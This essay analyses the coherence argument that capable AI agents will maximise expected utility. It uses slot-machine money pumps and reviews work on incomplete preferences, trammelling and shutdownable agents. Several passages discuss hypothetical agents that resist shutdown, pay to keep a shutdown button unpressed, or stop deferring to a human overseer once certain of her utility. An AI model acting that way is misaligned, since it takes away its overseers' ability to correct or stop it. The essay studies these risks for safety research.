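Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI start from the claim that a sufficiently capable agent will maximise expected utility. People usually support this claim with the coherence argument, according to which any other kind of agent will sooner or later needlessly lose something it wants. An agent that keeps choosing at random between unequal options could be a counterexample to this argument, or it could illustrate the argument by incurring such a loss.

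### The coherence argument and its premises

The argument goes back at least to Steve Omohundro's *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007). Eliezer Yudkowsky did much to spread it, for example in an essay called *Coherent Decisions Imply Consistent Utilities*. It relies on the idea of a dominated strategy. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. The argument then runs:

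1. Unless an agent's behaviour fits expected utility maximisation, the agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So the behaviour of sufficiently advanced artificial agents will fit expected utility maximisation.

People usually add that such agents will tend to gather resources and resist shutdown. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, still gives "coherence theorems" as one reason to expect agents to behave as utility maximisers. It also gives a reason that doesn't depend on these theorems, since reinforcement learning explicitly encodes an objective by training agents on a numerical reward. According to the paper, a serious drawback of the classical picture is that exact maximisation would take unlimited computing power.

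In his 2023 post *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, Thornley attacked the first premise, finding that none of the theorems people cite states it. The vNM theorem and its relatives, such as Leonard Savage's, identify the preferences that have an expected-utility representation but don't mention losses. Dutch book arguments concern bets that lose the agent money whatever happens, but they constrain its degrees of belief rather than its preferences. Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility theory "from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms" but, as Thornley points out, overlooked completeness.

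The complete class theorem comes closest. A policy is undominated if no alternative does better in some circumstances and at least as well in all the others. According to the theorem, the undominated policies are exactly those that maximise expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every circumstance a positive chance. The theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't be an argument for completeness. But a slot-machine player's goal is complete, so the theorem does apply to Thompson sampling. With one pull left, the sampler wins with probability 0.36 + 0.4θ, where θ is the unknown machine's rate. Neither machine alone does better at every θ, and the sampler's 60–40 mixture would be optimal for someone whose prior had a mean of 0.6, because the machines would then tie. So this single random choice is undominated, and it is a poor choice only by the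 sampler's own beliefs, which put the mean at 0.5.

The title of Thornley's post overstates his case, since any money-pump argument can be made into a theorem by listing its assumptions. The dispute is over whether those assumptions will hold for advanced agents. Completeness matters most. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives a money pump for each of the four vNM axioms, but, as Thornley notes, the pumps for the three axioms other than completeness assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

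### A money pump with three machines

The slot machines can illustrate the pump against completeness that Ruth Chang suggested in 1997 and Gustafsson discusses. A casino lets a player hold one machine and swap it before playing. The player starts with the 0.61 machine. The casino offers to swap it for the unknown machine and, if the player accepts, offers to swap the unknown machine for the 0.60 machine. The player knows about both offers in advance. Someone with a gap between the unknown machine and each of the others might accept both offers and end up with the 0.60 machine, even though they prefer the 0.61 machine they started with.

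A Thompson sampler that draws a new rate at each offer accepts the first swap with probability 0.39 and the second with probability 0.60, so it ends with the 0.60 machine in 23.4 per cent of runs (0.39 × 0.60). Because it doesn't play any machine between offers, its beliefs don't change, and the casino can repeat the trick at the same odds.

With one pull left, the sampler loses only 0.01 payouts each time, but the casino can exploit the width of the sampler's gap by offering a worse machine. If the last machine pays with known probability c, the average loss per run from ending up with it is 0.39 × c × (0.61 − c). This is greatest when c is 0.305. The sampler then ends up with that machine about 12 per cent of the time and loses an average of 0.036 payouts per run, about fifteen times as much as when c is 0.60.

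If the sampler draws one rate at the start and uses it for both offers, it gives up the 0.61 machine only when that rate is above 0.61. It then also refuses the 0.60 machine, so it never ends up with that machine. Throughout the episode it acts on a complete ranking, and an observer who saw a single run would find nothing unusual. The apparent gap in its preferences shows up only across runs, because the sampler swaps the 0.61 machine for the unknown one in 39 per cent of them.

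Thompson samplers for problems with long sequences of actions often keep the same sampled hypothesis for many steps, because an agent that changed its hypothesis at every step might never finish an exploration that took several. So an agent can have a practical reason to act on one complete ranking for a while, even when nobody is trying to exploit it.

However, avoiding the pump doesn't make the sampler richer. The table shows which machine each agent is left with and what it expects to win from one pull.

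| | Ends with 0.61 | Ends with unknown | Ends with 0.60 | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New draw at each offer | 0.610 | 0.156 | 0.234 | 0.591 |
| One draw for both offers | 0.610 | 0.390 | 0 | 0.567 |
| Expected utility maximiser | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.610 |

The sampler that the money pump exploits does better, by its own beliefs, than the one that avoids it. With one pull left, the unknown machine is worth only 0.50, so the player gains when the casino swaps it for the 0.60 machine. An agent that avoids every dominated strategy can still choose badly, even though pursuing one does show that an agent could have done better.

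### Remembering what one has turned down

A player with genuine gaps in its preferences could refuse either offer in the pump without acting against a preference. Thornley suggests that such agents follow a policy of never choosing an option they like less than one they have already turned down. Under this policy, a player who had given up the 0.61 machine would refuse the 0.60 one. Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows the offers in advance and can predict its own later choices. If the sampler that redraws at each offer adopts the policy, it gets exactly the same results in this pump as a sampler that keeps a single draw throughout, including the lower expected payout.

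Gustafsson's arguments rely on a principle he calls decision-tree separability, which makes the rational choice at any point depend only on what the agent can still reach from there. A player deciding whether to swap the unknown machine for the 0.60 one should therefore ignore having once held the 0.61 machine. If the swap would be permissible for someone who had never held the 0.61 machine, it is permissible for this player too. This is a reasonable view of rationality, similar to the advice to ignore sunk costs. But it is less useful for predicting what AI agents will do, because engineers can give an agent a memory and train the agent to use it. Thornley makes the same distinction between Gustafsson's claim that rationality requires the axioms and the claim the coherence argument needs, that advanced agents will satisfy them.

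An agent needs to remember its earlier choices to follow Thornley's policy. A DReST agent that can't remember its earlier runs could follow the policy within a run but not from one run to the next.

Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, describe a money pump that can go on forever. Their agent swaps A for B, pays ten cents to upgrade B to B+, swaps B+ for A and starts again. If A is the unknown machine, B and B+ are the 0.60 and 0.61 machines, and the fee is worth less than the upgrade, a sampler that redraws completes each cycle with probability 0.60 × 1 × 0.39, which is again 23.4 per cent. Bales and colleagues suggest that making plans or considering past decisions might protect the agent, but they leave the problem for others.

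They don't conclude that incomplete preferences are irrational. One of their reasons is that a finite mind can't maintain coherent preferences over infinitely many outcomes, so a theory that requires this demands the impossible. That argument is less persuasive for a machine with a simple goal, since the rule "more payouts are better" ranks infinitely many outcomes. Bales returned to the subject in 2023. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* argues that the step from avoiding exploitation to maximising expected utility fails, though he thinks we can learn from how it fails about how to model advanced AI.

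### Contracts that fill the gaps

Wentworth once thought that an agent with incomplete preferences could stay safe by accepting only trades that it strictly preferred. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, convinced him that this was wrong. Wentworth and David Lorell gave the reason in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which argues that such an agent has an incentive to commit in advance to more complete preferences, because doing so gives better results even by its original standards.

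In their example, John and David have to share a pizza, and they trade one topping for another only if both agree. David values mushroom at 1, pepperoni at 2 and anchovy at 3, while John values them at 2, 3 and 1. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a gap between anchovy and each of the others, which is the same pattern as the three slot machines. John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom, even though those two trades would have brought them pepperoni.

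Wentworth and Lorell have the two sign a contract that gives up some of these vetoes, at random if necessary. For example, suppose the pair start with mushroom 25 per cent of the time and anchovy 75 per cent, and are then offered a single trade, from mushroom to anchovy or from anchovy to pepperoni. With both vetoes in place, they keep the pizza they start with. If both gave up their vetoes completely, David's average would fall from 2.5 to 2.25, so he wouldn't sign. Suppose instead that John always allows the trade to anchovy and David allows the trade to pepperoni with probability one third. They then end with anchovy 75 per cent of the time, as before, and with pepperoni instead of mushroom the other 25 per cent. David's average rises to 2.75, and John's rises from 1.25 to 1.5.

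They claim that the trick works whenever an agent prefers B to A and has no preference between either of them and some third option C. Without any such trio, a utility function can represent the agent's preferences, so they infer that only a utility maximiser's preferences are stable. But the function they construct only ranks outcomes. Showing that the agent maximises *expected* utility would also require independence and continuity, and the contract establishes neither.

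Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as an intuitive sketch and point out several problems with it. The agent looks ahead when it signs the contract but not when it trades, which is odd for a single agent. This makes more sense if the foresight comes from outside the agent, such as from a designer, evolution or a training process. If the two parties have different beliefs about which offers are coming, there may be no contract that both would accept.

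### Looking ahead instead of signing

Thornley replied that the losses come from the veto rule, not from the gaps in preferences. He proposes the Caprice Rule, which says that an agent with several utility functions should avoid any sequence of trades if another available sequence does at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. The agent can choose at random among the remaining sequences.

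The table below shows how much the decision rule affects the player's probability of ending with the 0.60 machine. One column covers the pump already described. In the other, the player starts with the 0.60 machine, and the casino offers to swap it for the unknown machine, then to swap the unknown machine for the 0.61 machine.

| Decision rule | Start with 0.61, last offer 0.60 | Start with 0.60, last offer 0.61 |
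|---|---|---|
| Accept only what is strictly preferred | 0 | 1 |
| Thompson sampling, new draw at each offer | 0.234 | 0.60 |
| One draw, judging each offer alone | 0 | 0.60 |
| One draw, planning ahead | 0 | 0 |
| Caprice Rule | 0 | 0 |

In the second case, keeping one draw for the whole episode is not enough to avoid a dominated strategy. If the drawn rate is below 0.60, a short-sighted sampler refuses the unknown machine and never reaches the 0.61 one. Its ranking is complete for the episode, so the failure comes from a lack of foresight rather than from incomplete preferences.

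Wentworth objected that real agents seldom know which trades are coming, even if they can think about the future. Thornley answered that an agent can treat an uncertain later offer as part of a lottery and apply the rule to that. He also argued that agents that don't look ahead at all have no reason to change their preferences because of a loss they never notice. This second answer is too broad because, as a commenter pointed out, a short-sighted agent with circular preferences wouldn't notice its losses either, yet we expect training to penalise those losses and so remove the preferences. Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer, or a training process, might complete a short-sighted agent's preferences, but he says this differs from the traditional claim that advanced agents see for themselves that they should act like expected utility maximisers.

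He also showed that completing a short-sighted agent's preferences doesn't always help. For example, someone might pick mint with probability p and pistachio otherwise. Half the time, picking pistachio leads to an offer of mint choc chip, and the other half, picking mint leads to an offer of an improved pistachio. Since the person can't tell which situation they are in, they miss an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p). This is 0.5 whatever p is, so committing to one flavour gains nothing. If one situation is more likely than the other, committing can reduce the chance of a miss but not eliminate it.

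Thornley concedes that an agent with gaps in its preferences may let them close, or close them itself. An agent that prefers x to y has a reason to protect that preference, because losing it would lead to choices it now considers bad. But an agent with a gap between x and y wouldn't mind if its later self always chose x, so it has no such reason to protect the gap. Thornley called this a serious limitation when he first proposed using gaps to keep agents shutdownable.

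### Petersen's theorems and trammelling

Thornley's rules block particular money pumps. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, set out to show that a suitable rule blocks them all. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent first narrows the plans still open to it to those its preferences allow. It then picks any of these that was not worse than another of them from an earlier standpoint. The rule doesn't require preferences to be transitive, only that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one.

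He proves that an agent following the rule never ends up with a plan that another available plan strictly beats. The result covers agents that stick to a plan chosen at the outset (the easiest case), agents that reconsider at every step, and agents that predict their own later choices. For agents that reconsider at every step, when the outcome is uncertain, he has to assume that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. An agent can therefore have incomplete preferences and still avoid dominated strategies, so the first premise of the coherence argument is false as a general claim.

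One might still worry that the rule protects the agent by making the gaps in its preferences disappear from its behaviour. Earlier choices restrict later ones, so after enough choices the agent might act just like one with complete preferences. Petersen calls this trammelling.

Petersen argues that no trammelling occurs when the agent knows what choices it may face, or at least has probabilities for them. He describes a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have set off towards the water. In the comments, Wentworth replied that this puts all the trammelling at the start, because the agent picks a plan at time zero and then behaves as though its preferences were complete. He thought that if the agent happened to pick a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown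 button, it would then work to keep the button unpressed.

The sampler with a held draw behaves much as Wentworth describes. If it draws a rate of 0.9 for the unknown machine, it will pay to reach that machine for the rest of the episode, and if it draws 0.3, it will pay to avoid it. Petersen answered that what matters is whether the agent cares which permissible plan it gets, and that Thornley's further conditions are meant to stop it interfering with the button. He had not yet worked out formally how an agent subject to all the conditions would behave. His theorems show that agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid dominated plans, but not that such agents will refuse to pay to influence shutdown.

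Trammelling can occur when options turn up that the agent had never considered. For example, someone might turn down mint choc chip for pistachio, thinking the matter is settled, and then unexpectedly get the chance to swap the pistachio for plain mint. An extended version of Petersen's rule forbids the swap, because they would end up with something worse than the mint choc chip they turned down. They will now reliably keep the pistachio, despite having a preferential gap between it and the mint.

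Petersen proves a limit on trammelling. If the options fall into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes, then it can always choose arbitrarily between at least the best option in each class, however many choices it faces. In POST, each class contains the runs of one length, so the choice between the best short run and the best long run stays open. If the agent discovers only new routes to options it already knew about, no trammelling occurs.

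The limit depends on sorting the options this way, which isn't always possible. Thornley can compare mint ice cream with raisins to both plain mint and pistachio, but he can't compare plain mint to pistachio, so his ice cream preferences don't divide into classes. The result applies better to gaps that no improvement can close, like those in POST, than to ordinary human gaps. It also doesn't cover cases that combine unforeseen options with chance events.

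### Choosing at random between good plans

Choosing between plans at random can be a mistake even if none of the plans is dominated. For example, suppose a fair coin decides whether the unknown machine's rival will pay 0.61 or 0.60, and the agent sees the result before it chooses. A Thompson sampler takes the unknown machine with probability 0.39 when the rival pays 0.61 and 0.40 when it pays 0.60. Another agent never takes the unknown machine when the rival pays 0.61, and takes it with probability 0.79 when the rival pays 0.60. Both agents take the unknown machine with probability 0.395 overall, but the second does so only when the rival pays less.

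| Ends with | Thompson sampling | The other agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 machine | 0.305 | 0.500 |
| Unknown machine | 0.395 | 0.395 |
| 0.60 machine | 0.300 | 0.105 |

The other agent does better whatever the unknown rate is. The same argument applies to any agent that sometimes chooses an option over a sweetened rival and sometimes chooses the unsweetened rival over that option. This is the pattern by which an agent that chooses at random reveals a preferential gap. So an agent can have incomplete preferences without pursuing dominated strategies, but it can't reveal them through random choice without doing so, at least as judged before it knows which menu it will face. This doesn't conflict with Petersen's theorems, which apply to each plan the agent might pick, not to a lottery between plans. The contract in the pizza example also relies on the theorems not covering such lotteries.

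The objection applies only to an agent, or a designer, that plans across menus before seeing them. Once the menu is known, an agent with a gap has nothing to regret. The waste in this example is also tiny, about one payout in every 500 rounds. It could be much larger for a POST agent, because improving an option can't close its gaps.

### How much Thompson sampling counts against maximisation

Thompson sampling is a good counterexample to the second premise of the coherence argument if that premise covers every choice. It is a capable and widely used policy, yet it pursues dominated strategies whenever someone arranges the right offers. This rarely does harm in practice because people seldom arrange such offers. Visitors to a website, for example, don't offer its recommender system a sequence of swaps.

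The danger also shrinks as the sampler learns. If the unknown machine has paid 600 times in 1,000 pulls, the pump with the 0.61 and 0.60 machines succeeds about 13 per cent of the time. After 6,000 payouts in 10,000 pulls, it succeeds about 1 per cent of the time. If the machine has instead paid 80 times in 100 pulls, the sampler almost never accepts the second swap. A capable agent may remain exploitable in principle but lose very little in practice, so there may be little pressure to remove the weakness.

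Thompson sampling's random choices are only weak evidence against the conclusion that worries people, which is about what advanced agents will pursue. The sampler still aims to collect payouts, and its preferences over them are complete. If it can choose between 1,000 more pulls and immediate shutdown, it keeps playing every time, as a maximiser with the same goal would, because more pulls mean more payouts under every hypothesis it can draw. It would resist shutdown just as reliably if resisting took little effort. Drawing hypotheses makes an agent's behaviour random only where the best action differs between hypotheses, and resources and continued operation may well be useful under all of them.

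An agent whose preferences really were incomplete would be better evidence against the coherence argument. Petersen's theorems show that such an agent is possible, and the experiments with DReST suggest that training can produce something like one in simple settings. It is still unclear whether a more capable agent's preferences would stay incomplete, since the agent has no reason of its own to keep them that way.

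### Gaps in the preferences an assistant has to learn

The incomplete preferences of the people an AI system serves may also matter for safety. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a game in which a robot tries to maximise a human's utility but must learn it from her choices. The robot can carry out a proposal at once, do nothing, or defer to the human, who then either allows the proposal or switches the robot off.

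If the human always chooses what is better for her, the robot never does worse by deferring. If she makes random errors, a robot that is certain about her utility expects to choose better than she would, so it will not defer. A robot that is uncertain about her utility may defer, depending on the details.

Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers, and usually don't let people say that they can't compare them. Benavoli and colleagues model a person who judges options by two utility functions, ν₁ and ν₂. When she has to choose, she averages the two with a weight w on the first, and she draws a new weight each time from a distribution with mean t. If the weights vary little, she picks x over y with probability of approximately

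Φ( (tΔ₁ + (1−t)Δ₂) / (τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|) ),

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the advantages of x over y on the two functions, τ is the spread of the weights, and Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. Take t = 0.5 and τ = 0.1. If x is better by 1 on the first function and worse by 0.9 on the second, she picks it about 60 per cent of the time. If it is better by 1 and by 0.9, she picks it practically every time.

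To the robot, she looks like someone with a single utility function who makes mistakes. A robot that is certain of that function will stop deferring to her, although she has made no mistakes. If she can say that two options are incomparable, and the robot learns both of her utility functions, then no other action beats deferring to her. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current methods of alignment are flawed from the start because they force people to choose.

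That conclusion is probably too strong. In their model, the robot refuses supervision only when it has no uncertainty. By their definition, such a robot knows the human's utility perfectly, so overruling her errors would serve her well. They reply that the result doesn't depend on the robot being right, and a robot that is certain of the wrong utility function is indeed the dangerous case. But allowing incomparable answers doesn't solve this problem by itself, because if the human also makes errors, a robot that is certain of both her utility functions still has a better option than deferring.

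The person in this model draws a new weight for each question, much as a Thompson sampler draws a new hypothesis for each pull. An assistant that mistook her for a Thompson sampler might offer her more information when she needs the assistant to let her decide.

For shutdown itself, Benavoli and colleagues give up continuity instead of completeness. They first consider a fixed bonus for obeying a shutdown instruction. If obeying is worth 50 and each task is worth up to 10, the robot might still disobey to finish six tasks, so the bonus would have to grow with the number of tasks. They therefore have the robot compare options by obedience first and consider its tasks only to break ties. This ranking can be complete, but it violates continuity because no amount of work can make up for disobedience.

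Absolute priority is hard to combine with uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive a car, since driving always carries some risk of killing someone. They expect less trouble with shutdown, because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences. But a robot that applied the priority to expected values would sacrifice any amount of useful work to become even slightly more likely to obey a later shutdown instruction.
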